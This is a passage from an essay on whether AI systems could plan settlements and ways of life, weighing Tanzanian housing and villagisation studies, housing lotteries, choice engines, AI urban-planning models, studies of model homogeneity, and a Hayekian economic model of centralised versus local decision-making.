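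$$y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 P_i + \beta_2 d_i + \beta_3 (d_i \times P_i) + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is an outcome for block $i$, such as the size of its buildings, $P_i$ is 1 if the block lies inside a planned area and 0 if it lies outside, $d_i$ is its distance from the boundary, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the outcome the equation does not explain. The terms with $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ allow housing to change gradually with distance on each side of the boundary, so $\beta_1$ measures the jump at the boundary. The controls include the distance to the city centre.

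Satellite images of all seven cities showed that buildings in the planned areas covered about 12% more ground. In a detailed survey of three of the cities, which let the researchers leave out sheds and garages, the difference was about 50%. Houses in the planned areas were also 23 percentage points more likely to have electricity, which the programme had not provided, and their estimated value was about 56% higher, though their roofs were no better. In Dar es Salaam, Michaels and colleagues estimate that the plan raised the value of land by at least $75 to $100 per square metre, at a cost of no more than $8 to $13.

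Their explanation is that public and private investment supported each other. People who could count on a road, a water main and a secure plot found it worthwhile to build a good house, and neighbourhoods of good houses maintained their roads and mains.

Some of the gap could arise because richer people bought into the planned areas. To check this, Michaels and colleagues compared houses that belonged to the same owner, which removed up to a third of the difference in quality. The planned areas did attract better-educated residents, but about 45% of adults there had no more than primary schooling. The programme largely excluded the very poorest from the start, and the researchers can't rule out that it drew some investment away from other parts of the same cities.

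A follower of Scott might also object that the housing quality index based on satellite images counts regular layout, meaning that neighbouring buildings face the same way, as a sign of quality. This is just what high modernists mistook for success. The objection has some force, but the planned areas also do better on house size, electricity and estimated value, none of which measures regularity. More regular blocks also tended to have more valuable houses.

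The programme also included twelve existing squatter settlements, which got roads and water mains at about the same cost per square metre, but no formal plots. By the 2010s their housing was no better than that of nearby areas, and sometimes worse, and their infrastructure had apparently decayed. The researchers advise caution because people already lived in these settlements, which left no clean comparison. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that planners should always work with what residents have already built.

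### What villagisation left behind

The ujamaa villages have a more mixed legacy. Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2025), in *State Building in a Diverse Society*, asked whether the policy changed how Tanzanians thought about their country decades later. In 1968 the government added Political Education, which stressed the nation over the tribe, to the primary curriculum from the fourth year. Children in the new villages experienced both the resettlement and the lessons.

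The study uses a difference-in-differences design. Within each district, it measured the gap in attitudes between people born in 1960–1971, who were young enough for the new lessons while the policy lasted, and people born in 1948–1959, who were too old. It then tested whether this gap was larger in districts where more of the rural population lived in registered villages in 1978. This comparison cancels out permanent differences between districts and generational differences shared across a whole zone of the country. The main sample was 849 people in 52 districts, surveyed in 2005 and 2008.

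The effect was larger in the younger group. An increase of one standard deviation (a common unit of spread) in villagisation raised their identification with Tanzania over their ethnic group by 0.226 standard deviations. It also raised their agreement that citizens should show more respect for authority (by 0.169) and that government should look after people like a parent (by 0.230). They seemed somewhat keener on one-party rule, though that estimate is imprecise. They were no more trusting of other ethnic groups, and they had lower incomes.

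The scheme did achieve one of its important aims. Carlitz and colleagues note that Tanzania has had very little internal conflict for such a diverse country, while Mozambique and Ethiopia, whose governments also moved millions of people into villages, had long conflicts. But the scheme also left a generation less inclined to hold its leaders to account. It is also hard to judge the policy by the survivors' good opinion of the state, because the policy produced that opinion.

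The study supports a narrower conclusion than that the villages worked. National identity rose only among people who had completed primary school, and resettlement without the new lessons seems to have had little effect. The gain therefore came mainly from the curriculum, though the curriculum worked better where officials had broken up the old hierarchies. The design also can't detect harm that affected all ages in a district alike, such as burned houses or lost harvests. The study counts people in registered villages, some of which officials had merely relabelled.

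*Land Reform, Property Rights and Private Investment* (Makamu, 2016) used surveys from 2008, 2010 and 2012 to compare farming in villages that the ujamaa campaign had created with farming in other villages in the same small administrative areas. Clan heads had customarily allocated land, but the new villages assigned plots to individual households. Farmers in the new villages were 9.94 percentage points more likely to have the right to sell their land or borrow against it. They were also 2.77 points more likely to plant trees, a rise of 24% on a low base, and more likely to use improved seed. Women were more likely to own a plot. But harvests per hectare were no larger.

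This is weaker evidence than the other two studies provide. Officials did not choose village sites at random, so the two kinds of village might have differed from the start. Makamu tested for this by randomly labelling half of the ordinary villages "ujamaa", and found no difference between the halves. But a random label should show no difference in any case, so the test can't establish whether the real ujamaa villages were already different. If his results hold, a campaign for communal farming ironically did its lasting good by strengthening private rights to land. Carlitz and colleagues summarise a doctoral thesis by their co-author Philip Osafo-Kwaako, which found better schooling and public services but lower household consumption in the areas the campaign had affected.

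### What the contrast says about the diagnoses

The two Tanzanian schemes are unusually comparable because the same government ran both in the same years and laid out both in straight lines. The comparison counts most clearly against blaming uniformity for the failures, at least uniformity of layout. Standard plots on a regular plan did better than the irregular land next door. Regularity may even have helped by keeping the roads open and making plots easier to buy and sell. But the serviced plots were uniform only in outline. People built what they wanted and could afford on them, whereas an ujamaa plan could fix the size of the house, the acreage and sometimes the crop.

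That difference also reduced what the planners had to know. They needed to find land that drained properly and lay near main roads and jobs, which surveyors can do. Each household then used its own knowledge of its money and needs. A ministry that chose the crops for a semi-arid district needed far more knowledge than it had. This fits the diagnosis of missing knowledge, but planners can solve that problem by deciding less.

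The comparison with serviced plots fits the diagnosis of powerlessness equally well. People applied for the plots, paid for them and could eventually sell them, and nobody moved them there by force. Because the planners both left more to residents and forced them less, we can't tell from the comparison which of the two made the difference. It also provides little evidence about correction, since owners could rebuild a house whenever they liked, but the roads and plot lines stayed where the planners had put them.

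There are other reasons to be cautious about comparing Sites and Services with ujamaa. Sites and Services aimed to provide decent housing, while ujamaa aimed to remake farming and build a socialist nation. Land at the edge of a growing city also gains value in ways that a remote village's land does not. The researchers measured different things, so we can't say how serviced plots affected political attitudes or how villagisation affected housing quality. Some rural schemes have also gone well. Makamu mentions Kenya's settlement of its highlands in the 1960s. The government bought large European-owned estates and divided them among African smallholders, whose output and cash incomes rose immediately. That suggests the rural setting doesn't fully explain the failure in Tanzania, though the Kenyan farmers were gaining good land rather than being forced off their own.

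For AI, the Tanzanian success is evidence about a modest kind of design, close to the district plan that a council can reject, except that the planners didn't draw the houses. It is a fairly encouraging precedent for an AI system that lays out streets and plots in the same way. A system that also decided residents' work, schooling and customs would be closer to ujamaa, and house prices in Dar es Salaam would be little evidence in its favor.

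### Planned housing by lottery

Housing lotteries offer a cleaner test, because chance decides who gets a place in the planned neighbourhood. They have produced strikingly different results.

In 1987 a trade union for poor women in Ahmedabad, India, held a lottery among 497 women who rolled cigarettes at home. The 110 winners could rent new houses at less than half the usual rent in a colony 7.5 miles from the city centre. Barnhardt, Field and Pande (2016), in *Moving to Opportunity or Isolation?*, traced the women fourteen years after the houses were allocated. The winners were no better off than the losers in income, employment, health or their children's outcomes. They lived farther from their grown-up children and were less likely to know somebody who would lend to them. Thirty-four percent of the winners had never moved in, and another 32% had later left.

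Addis Ababa has allocated more than 200,000 subsidised flats by lottery, most of them in huge new neighbourhoods on former farmland. Franklin (2025), in *The Demand for and Impacts of Government Housing*, followed applicants for eight years. More than half of the winners moved in, although they could have rented the flat out at the market price and stayed where they were. He found no harm to employment, income or children's education. After three years the winners had weaker social networks than the losers and felt less supported. By the eighth year most of these differences had faded or reversed, and the winners had fewer conflicts with their neighbours and took part in more community groups.

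Agness and Getahun (2024), in *Housing and Human Capital*, surveyed 2,987 households from the same programme and found more favourable results. An average of eight years after the draw, winners' children were 10.5% more likely to have completed secondary school and 16% more likely to have gone on to further study. The gains came almost entirely in families that lived in their flats, which suggests that the new surroundings mattered and not just the money. The two studies' results differ on education, perhaps because the samples were different, and on how many winners moved in. Agness and Getahun found that only 40% did, while 35% rented their flats out and 17% sold them. J-PAL, a network that promotes randomised trials, puts the share renting out at 39% and reports a large improvement in the quality of winners' housing.

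Results elsewhere are just as varied, so planning itself doesn't seem to have a typical effect. Agness and Getahun cite gains for children in another Indian lottery and in a Chilean programme that placed families in desirable neighbourhoods, but losses for children displaced by a slum-clearance scheme.

Franklin suggests reasons why Addis Ababa did better than Ahmedabad. The new neighbourhoods were big and dense enough to attract jobs and minibuses, and for residents to make new friends. Winners could also rent out their flats freely, so people who would have been hurt by moving could stay put and collect the rent. The Ahmedabad colony was tiny, and its rules banned subletting. This contrast supports the view that exit matters, meaning that people can really leave without losing more than they can bear, but the cities also differed in size and location. Neither lottery forced anyone to move,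 and both gave winners a valuable subsidy, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a planner gives people no choice.

The Ethiopian results also raise a question about when to judge a settlement. A researcher who visited after three years would have reported isolation, much as Brasília's first residents complained of *brasilite*. Five years later, the same researcher would have found people fairly content with their neighbourhoods. Time does not always help, though, since fourteen years were not enough in Ahmedabad.

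Ahmedabad is a difficult case for every side of this argument because the women's own union, rather than a distant ministry, had campaigned for the houses. Every eligible member entered the draw, and every winner made the down payment. If a planner, human or artificial, had asked the winners beforehand whether they wanted to move, they would presumably have said yes. Barnhardt and colleagues conclude that people left because the move had separated them from relatives and neighbours they could rely on, and several women who had left said that the isolation was too much for them.

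## The case that AI could fit a way of life to each person

Optimists about AI planning can accept that many planned settlements failed their residents. They reply that AI could do three things the old planners couldn't: gather the local knowledge of everyone a plan affects, revise the plan continuously as results come in, and give different people different arrangements. The next two sections test the first two claims. The third needs separate treatment, because a planner could know every household well and still build them all the same house.

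The old planners built for an average resident partly because variety was expensive. To give each of 250 households its own plot, house and crops, a planning office would have needed staff to interview every family, draw every plan, check that the plans fitted together, and keep track of what each family had been promised. A language model could hold 250 long interviews in an afternoon and draft 250 plans overnight, for very little money. That would remove one pressure towards uniformity, but not the main ones in Scott's account, which came from officials wanting orderly villages that were easy to count and control.

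### Choice engines

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who helped popularise "nudging" people towards better choices, has studied how treating everyone alike can do harm. In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) reports that calorie labels seem to change the behaviour of people with good self-control more than that of the people the labels are meant to help. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks have the same problem, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about $1 not to see them. Reports on home energy use save households money on average, but some households would pay to stop receiving them. A policy can therefore work on average but leave people worse off overall if it mostly changes the behaviour of people who had no need to change.

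Sunstein's remedy is the choice engine, a tool that asks people about themselves and recommends options. Someone buying a laptop might say that it must cost under $1,200, weigh less than three pounds and run for eight hours, and the engine would list the machines that qualify. It could also correct for common mistakes. Many people give too much weight to costs they pay today, so an engine might point out that a car costing $800 more will save $8,000 in fuel over ten years. A mildly paternalistic engine offers a menu, a firmer one asks "are you sure?" and adds extra clicks, and a very paternalistic one forbids some options. Sunstein prefers to leave people a great deal of freedom, and argues in *Liberal AI* (2026) that personalisation is itself a way of respecting it.

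In a planned town, a choice engine could ask a new family about its work, health, children and habits, and suggest a few combinations of home, school and commute for the family to choose from. This is much closer to the nurse's chatbot than to an ujamaa village.

Whoever runs such a system could use it to serve themselves. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) trace both the benefits and the harms of algorithms largely to personalisation, and think unsophisticated consumers are especially at risk. For example, the data used to find a suitable mortgage for someone could also be used to predict whether they are likely to read the fees.

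Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects even to an honest engine. Sunstein wants engines to steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias. But if someone eats sensibly all day and then raids the fridge at ten at night, the engine has to treat the snack as either a lapse or one of the day's pleasures, so it partly decides what counts as good for that person. Cosmos Institute also expects people who defer to an engine for years to lose the ability to judge for themselves. It cites an experiment in which high-school students with ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice work but 17% lower on exams they took without it.

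That experiment shows that people learn less when a machine does their exercises, but not that they forget what they want. The laptop buyer also set her own criteria, and an engine that works from a user's criteria leaves the important judgment to the user. The objection is stronger when people have no clear criteria. Few parents could list what they want from a school as clearly as what they want from a laptop, so an engine that recommends schools would have to supply many of the criteria itself.

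### Intermediaries that bargain for groups

A choice engine can recommend only what somebody already sells. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* is a 2025 proposal by Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman to change what suppliers offer. They argue that companies charge for things easy to measure, such as hours or subscriptions, because measuring whether a customer benefited costs too much. Large companies also write one contract for millions of customers. Giving each customer a personal AI negotiator wouldn't change this, they say, because no large company wants to manage a billion different contracts worth $20 each.

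They propose an AI intermediary that bargains for many people at once and pays suppliers according to how much good they did. Their example is car repair, and it works like this:

1. The intermediary interviews car owners about what they want. One might care about how long the car will last, another about how it looks.
2. It groups owners with similar cars and wishes, so that each group is worth a garage's attention.
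3. Garages bid for a group with a lowest and a highest price, and the result decides where in that range the payment falls. A confident garage might accept $200 if the car soon breaks down in return for $700 if it runs well for two years, while a cautious one might bid $400 and $500.
4. The intermediary assigns groups to garages by their bids and past results.
5. It checks with the owners later and pays accordingly, with insurance or loans to support garages in the meantime.

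Some industries already work this way. Airlines pay for engine maintenance by the hour of flight, and some health insurers pay according to patients' health instead of the number of treatments. Klingefjord and Edelman think AI could extend such contracts to benefits that only a conversation can reveal, and they mention turning property developers' vague promises about "community" into enforceable terms. A contract of that kind would have given someone a financial reason to prevent the loneliness in the Ahmedabad colony, but only if the intermediary had asked about loneliness, and nobody involved in that scheme seems to have expected it.

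The proposal is supported more by these precedents than by results of its own. The plan was to test an intermediary on 200 people in the summer of 2025 by matching them with social events and paying the organisers. In August, the Meaning Alignment Institute was looking for people to test a social app for this research.

Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* objects that the intermediary's prices would reflect its own definition of benefit. In an ordinary market, prices come from people who risk their own money guessing what others will want. An intermediary has to turn a wish like "I'd like to feel at home here" into something it can assess, and most customers would never look at how it did so. Klingefjord and Edelman propose audited non-profit ownership, open methods of assessment, and competition between several intermediaries as safeguards. These would help against fraud,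 but they would not make "feeling at home" any easier to score.

### Describing what people value

Delaying the scoring is one way to reduce that difficulty. In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue that large institutions miss what matters to people because they record it in numbers. They borrow the term "thick description" from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who used it for an account of what people do and what it means to them. Trobriand Islanders, for example, once crossed dangerous seas in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A ledger would make these trades look pointless, whereas a thick description would explain that the objects brought honour and standing.

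Kommers and colleagues link this to Scott's idea of legibility. A state that asked everyone what they want would get millions of different answers and have no way to use them, so it asks standard questions instead. Language models can read those millions of answers. Kommers and colleagues suggest that a model could study what people say in a particular setting, draft themes suited to it, and mark how strongly each theme appears in each account, while human researchers check a sample of the results.

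This is a proposal rather than an experiment, and it still uses numbers at the end, since the marking might run from 0 to 3. A planner choosing between two sites for a market needs some way to compare them. But themes drawn from residents' own accounts will probably miss less than a form officials wrote in advance.

Kommers and colleagues also describe two risks. The idea might fail and impose one culture's standards less noticeably than a census form does. It might also succeed, and a government could then use it to find out what millions of people privately think. An AI planner that tailors a life to each person needs this kind of information, so personalisation makes residents far more legible to the planner than any village register did.

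### AI systems that design neighbourhoods

Researchers have already built AI systems that lay out neighbourhoods, though these are much less personal than the proposals above. In *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a model by scoring each plan it drew, so that it gradually learned to draw plans that scored higher. For two Beijing neighbourhoods of about four square kilometres each, it kept the existing roads and housing and decided where to put facilities such as schools, hospitals, shops and offices.

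The score for these neighbourhoods combined service and ecology, and a separate test on an invented neighbourhood added a traffic score for the road network. Ecology measured how well parks and open space covered the area. Service measured how many of five everyday needs (education, medical care, work, shopping and entertainment) people could meet close to home. In symbols,

$$\text{service} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}\mathbb{1}\left[d_{ij}\le 500\text{ m}\right]$$

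where $n$ is the number of residential blocks, $d_{ij}$ is the distance from block $i$ to the nearest facility of kind $j$, and the bracketed term is 1 if that distance is 500 metres or less and 0 otherwise. A block with a school, a shop and an office nearby but no clinic or cinema scores 3/5.

Eight professional planners did the same tasks as the model. In one neighbourhood, the model beat the best of them by 13.6% on service and 15.4% on ecology. In the other, no planner's design beat the model's on both measures. The planners took 50 to 100 minutes per plan, while the model took less than a second. Zheng and colleagues also showed 100 designers ten pairs of plans without saying which were the AI's. The designers had no clear preference in most pairs, but strongly preferred the AI's plan in a few.

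These results show that the model is very good at raising its score. It was trained on more than a million practice plans, while the planners had about an hour to work with a measure that covers a small part of their job. The judges in the blind test were designers looking at drawings, not future residents. Zheng and colleagues say that real planning must also deal with land ownership, rights of way, segregation and gentrification, and that most of their experiments ignored hundreds of ordinary planning rules. They present the model as an assistant to human planners.

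The formula also leaves out differences between residents. A clinic 499 metres away counts in full and one 501 metres away doesn't count at all, whether the block houses students or people in wheelchairs. The formula still relies on the average resident Scott describes, but with five standard needs instead of a fixed amount of housing and water.

Later systems do more to customise. In *Intelli-Planner*, by Yong, Sun and colleagues (2026), a language model uses data on a neighbourhood's ages and incomes, and a description of the style someone wants, to set targets for each type of land. It also plays the parts of residents, developers and government officials, and rates the finished plan. The system's plans scored 45% higher than the existing neighbourhood in Beijing, 32% higher in Chicago and 27% higher in Madrid. But plans with randomly assigned land uses also outscored the real neighbourhoods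 in all three cities. Yong and colleagues explain that planners laid out those neighbourhoods decades ago with other goals in mind. That is a fair explanation, but a score that ranks random land use above a working neighbourhood is weak evidence of where people would rather live. The simulated residents, developers and officials did prefer the real neighbourhoods to the random plans, though no real resident gave an opinion.

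Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the approach more flexible in *CityPlanner*. Their system is a language-model agent that reads the files for a planning task, writes a plan, runs a program that scores it, and tries again. The same agent can allocate land, add roads or place charging stations. It got the best score in eight of nine comparisons, which covered three tasks at three sizes, though older search methods came close in several. Zhang and colleagues compared it only with other software. Somebody still has to write the scoring program, and the agent can't detect a need that the program leaves out.

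Other researchers also expect AI to assist planners for now. Zheng, Xu and colleagues, in *Urban planning in the era of large language models*, describe the models as intelligent assistants. *Generative AI for Urban Planning and Design*, a review of the field, calls the technology a supplement because it can't yet produce complete plans that meet regulations without human help. AI is improving fast, so that limit may not last long. But better models will not settle what the score should contain.

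### Streets can't differ for each resident

However capable the AI is, personalisation is also limited because much of a way of life consists of things people share, such as a street, which can't be different for each neighbour.

Zheng and colleagues' own results can illustrate this. They asked their model for two styles of plan, one that emphasised nearby services and one that emphasised greenery. Suppose that Amina and Karl live next door to each other. Amina can't drive and cares four times as much about service as about ecology. Karl works from home, loves trees, and cares four times as much about ecology. If we weight the two scores accordingly, we get:

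| | Service plan | Green plan |
|---|---|---|
| Service score | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Ecology score | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Value to Amina | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Value to Karl | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two | 0.655 | 0.660 |

The two plans are almost equal on average, but each leaves one neighbour much worse off than the other plan would. Even with perfect knowledge of both people, somebody would still have to decide who gives way, or how to compensate the loser.

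Optimists can fairly reply that an AI planner can search for compromises a person would miss. In one of the Beijing neighbourhoods, under different requirements for facilities and parks, the model found a plan that scored 0.71 on service and 0.73 on ecology. If a plan like that fitted Amina and Karl's street, it would be worth 0.71 to her and 0.73 to him, which is better for her than the service plan and not much worse for him than the green one. This is a real benefit, but it comes from designing one street well for both of them rather than giving each their own.

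An intermediary could also bargain for neighbours as a group. Klingefjord and Edelman want contracts to cover outcomes that people share, such as a concert that a whole group of friends enjoys. This works when the friends want roughly the same thing, but otherwise the intermediary has to weigh one friend's enjoyment against another's, as planners had to do on a larger scale.

Other parts of life are also shared, though less obviously. An AI tutor can set each child different lessons, but children also need classmates who are there at the same time and have learned some of the same things. Languages and manners work because other people know them too, so a language designed for one person would be useless, and a custom greeting would only cause confusion.

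Too much tailoring can destroy things people share. In 1929 the Soviet government put many workers on a continuous week, with staggered days off so that factories never had to close. Workers got one day in five off instead of one in seven, but often not the same day as their husbands, wives or friends. People hated it, and within a few years the government went back to a common day of rest. An AI system that fitted everyone's working hours to their own body clock could also leave families and friends with less time together, even if it was meant to help them.

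Personalisation therefore works best for things people don't have to share, such as the inside of a home, a diet or a course of study. But people can often arrange these for themselves. On Tanzania's serviced plots, people built a variety of houses without any AI, because the planners marked out the plots and let them build. AI would help most where people lack the money or expertise to arrange things themselves. For example, a family that could never afford an architect might get a house designed around a disabled child's needs.

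### Would the plans really differ?

Even where arrangements could vary, AI systems might not vary them much. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. They measured similarity with software that turns each answer into a list of numbers and compares the lists, where 1 means identical. When the same model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most called it a river.

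Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found this evidence weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request only with answers to different requests, which score about 0.1 for similarity because they have no subject in common. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% of same-request pairs above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. So a real effect remains, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

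Neither study compared the models with people, who have also described time as a river since the ancient Greeks. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them. They accept that models concentrate on a favourite idea, since the river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 time metaphors they gathered from 15 newer models. The strongest rewordings of the request reduced the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 48% to about 35%, but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas.

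Writing metaphors is very different from planning towns, and these experiments gave every model the same request with no information about the person asking. An AI planner would start from a different interview with each household, which should make its plans differ. But people leave a great deal unsaid. If a thousand families ask only for somewhere quiet to raise children, the model has to fill in the rest, and it could give them all its most common answer. Asking the model to be more original wouldn't solve this, because an unusual house doesn't necessarily suit the family living in it. Interviewers could ask more questions, but some of what people want is tacit knowledge that they can't easily put into words. People's wishes might also grow more alike if they all take advice from similar systems, a form of preference shift.

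### Would competing AI systems help?

A natural remedy is to let many AI systems compete to design for people. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to think this could work. Even if no single system's aims quite match yours, some mixture of their aims will be close to yours if the systems err in different ways. Under certain conditions, competition can then serve you about as well as one perfectly aligned system would.

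Suppose you give quiet a weight of 50 out of 100 when choosing a home, and give the rest to nearby shops. A mixture of three systems that give quiet 20, 60 and 90 can match your view, but no mixture of systems that give it 70, 80 and 90 can, because all three give quiet too much weight. With more than two things to weigh, the possible mixtures form a region called the convex hull of the systems' aims, and the argument holds only if your aims lie in or near it.

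Whether they do depends on how independent the systems' errors are. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not give real diversity if the models share training data and methods. Their evidence is about models' writing, not their goals, so it doesn't show that the systems make the same errors. But it does make it unsafe to assume that ten companies' planners will have ten different outlooks. Cosmos Institute doubts competing intermediaries for a separate reason. Customers would be choosing between rival theories of their own good, built by systems they can't design, and this isn't obviously better than choosing between rival products.

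Competition also does little for things that neighbours share. Amina and Karl could hire different AI advisers who each argued brilliantly for their client, but the town would still build one street. They could both have the street they want only if one of them moved elsewhere. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a society of many communities that people could freely choose among, but it would suit Amina and Karl only if they would rather move than live with the wrong street.

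## Whether AI can learn what residents know

An AI planner can draw a different plan for every household, but the plans will suit people only if the planner knows roughly what they know. Tanzania's farmers knew a great deal about their land that the officials who moved them did not. Economists have argued for about a century over whether a planner can acquire such knowledge, and AI has reopened the argument.

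### Hayek, Polanyi and three obstacles

In the 1930s the economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner argued that a planning board with enough information could direct a whole economy efficiently. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, replied that no board could get that information. He accepted that well-chosen experts might be best placed to hold scientific knowledge. But people also rely on "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper knowing which cargo steamers are about to sail half empty. Nearly everyone has some knowledge of this kind that nobody else has, and it goes out of date quickly.

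Hayek thought that statistics couldn't convey this knowledge to central planners. Whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters. An acre that floods at the right time of year and an acre that never floods both count as one acre in a ministry's table. Market economies use prices instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce. Rents convey a little of what residents know about a town, but much of what makes a place good to live in, such as having a sister nearby, has no price that a planner could look up.

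Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, described a different difficulty, that "we can know more than we can tell." A cyclist stays upright by making small steering corrections that she couldn't describe, and a lecture on angular momentum wouldn't teach anyone else to ride. This tacit knowledge makes up much of what Scott calls metis.

In a 1968 lecture, translated as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (2002), Hayek also argued that competition between businesses is worth having only because it reveals facts that nobody would otherwise know, just as nobody would hold a race if they already knew the winner. Until someone opens a café on a particular corner, nobody knows whether it will make money, not even the people who would become its customers.

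An AI planner therefore faces three obstacles:

- Some knowledge is scattered. Each farmer can say which of her fields floods, but nobody has asked them all.
- Some knowledge is hard to state. An experienced farmer can tell by feel when the soil is ready for planting, but she can't fully explain how.
- Some knowledge doesn't exist until people act. Nobody can know how the neighbours in a new village will get on before they live there.

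Much of what Tanzania's planners didn't know was scattered among farmers but easy to record. A farmer could have told an official that a site was too dry or too far from the fields. The ministry didn't need millions of answers to learn that one site was unfit to farm, even though Scott is probably right that no ministry in 1974 could have processed what millions of farmers knew. To that extent, the planners were ignorant because they didn't ask or because nobody made them listen, and better technology for gathering knowledge doesn't fix that.

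### A model of who should decide

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) turned Hayek's argument into a small economic model to see what AI changes. The model has two local managers and a headquarters, like a chain with two cafés. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns her own.

All three put in effort that no contract can specify in advance, such as learning what people in a neighbourhood like to eat, and then bargain over the proceeds. Ownership changes what each of them could get without the others, which affects how much effort is worth making.

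The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, $\lambda$, is at least 1 and measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters directs both cafés together. The local autonomy parameter, $\alpha$, lies between 0 and 1. It is the value a manager's effort could have if she ran her own café alone, as a fraction of its value when she runs that café alongside headquarters.

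Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, which pays each party the average of what it adds across the six orders in which headquarters and the two managers could join the business. They assume that the managers can't team up without headquarters. In three of the orders, a manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can make alone. In one, she joins after headquarters but before the other manager. In the remaining two, she joins last, and what she adds is the same whoever owns the cafés.

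Let $v$ be the value of a little extra effort by a manager who works with headquarters and one café. The part of her reward that depends on ownership is then

$$\tfrac{1}{6}\lambda v \ \text{ if headquarters owns both cafés,} \qquad \tfrac{1}{6}v + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha v \ \text{ if she owns hers.}$$

The first amount is larger when

$$\lambda > 1 + 3\alpha.$$

Headquarters always tries harder when it owns the cafés. If the managers also try harder under central ownership, it must produce more in total. Central ownership can still produce more when the managers try less hard, because the extra effort by headquarters sometimes outweighs the managers' weaker effort.

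If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. Suppose an extra hour of a manager's effort is worth $6 when she works with headquarters. As an owner, she gets $1.60 of it from the terms above ($1 plus 60 cents). Under central ownership, she gets $\lambda$ dollars. If the multiplier $\lambda$ is 2, she gets $2, and central ownership is better. If it is 1.3, she gets $1.30, and the condition doesn't settle which is better.

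The result changes if each café is useless without what its manager knows and she can't pass that knowledge on. Headquarters can own both cafés, but when it is working with only one manager, the second café adds nothing. The multiplier then no longer affects the comparison, and the manager gets $1 under central ownership and $1.60 as an owner, however large the gains from coordination might have been. Headquarters tries equally hard either way, so local ownership is better, as Hayek concluded.

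AI matters in this model because it makes knowledge transferable. If headquarters can learn what the manager knows from sales records, cameras and transcripts, the multiplier and the original condition apply again. AI therefore removes a barrier to central control, but whether control is then centralised depends on how much there is to gain from coordination.

Headquarters also needs the capacity to use what it learns. With $N$ similar managers and a headquarters that can handle only $K$ of them, the condition becomes

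$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With 250 managers and $\alpha$ at 0.2, a headquarters needs a multiplier of about 6 if it can handle 50 of them, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 250. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to greatly increase the number a headquarters can handle.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's best example comes from the 1980s, when Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and even hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said that the manager's job was to carry out the plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. That fits their prediction, but retailers can grow for many reasons, and a large company may still leave decisions to its shops.

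### When the managers are residents

Some of the model applies fairly well to towns as well as cafés. A household can do almost nothing with its own stretch of sewer, so $\alpha$ is close to 0 and even small gains from coordination favour a central plan. A household can do nearly everything with its own kitchen, so $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the threshold is about 4. It is hard to see how a planner could make a kitchen four times as valuable by running it together with the neighbours' kitchens. Tanzania's serviced plots divided decisions in much this way, with planners laying the roads and water mains and residents building the houses. The model gives a reason to keep that division even if an AI planner could learn everything about everyone's kitchen.

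Other parts of the model carry over badly. It ranks arrangements by the total value they produce, which makes sense for a café chain that counts its takings. But Hayek's essay concerned ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". Amina needs the clinic nearby and Karl wants the trees, and there is no agreed way to add these into a total. The three parties in the model also choose the ownership arrangement together at the start, so a manager who would lose by it can ask for compensation, which the ujamaa farmers had no chance to do.

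Central ownership can also increase the total while taking away a manager's fallback, which weakens her position in the next negotiation. But a resident's fallback may be her house or the field that feeds her family. The people in the model also don't care who decides, as long as the decision is good.

Another simplification in the model is that once knowledge can be transferred, it reaches headquarters complete and accurate. But residents who expect to lose from a plan have good reason to keep quiet or exaggerate. A planner could check what they say only by watching them, which has drawbacks of its own.

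Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give their own reasons some decisions might stay local. People may remain better at tasks that depend on touch or on reading a face. Rare cases leave little data to learn from, and unusual tastes are hard to predict. Distance can matter even if AI makes every decision, since a signal can take more than 20 minutes to reach Mars and a rover can't always wait that long. Laws may require a human decision-maker or prevent companies from pooling data, and people may want a human judge or therapist. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the exceptions that rest on human skill to shrink as AI improves. Signal delay hardly matters in a town, but residents' unusual needs and their wish to run their own lives matter a lot. That wish may persist however good AI gets.

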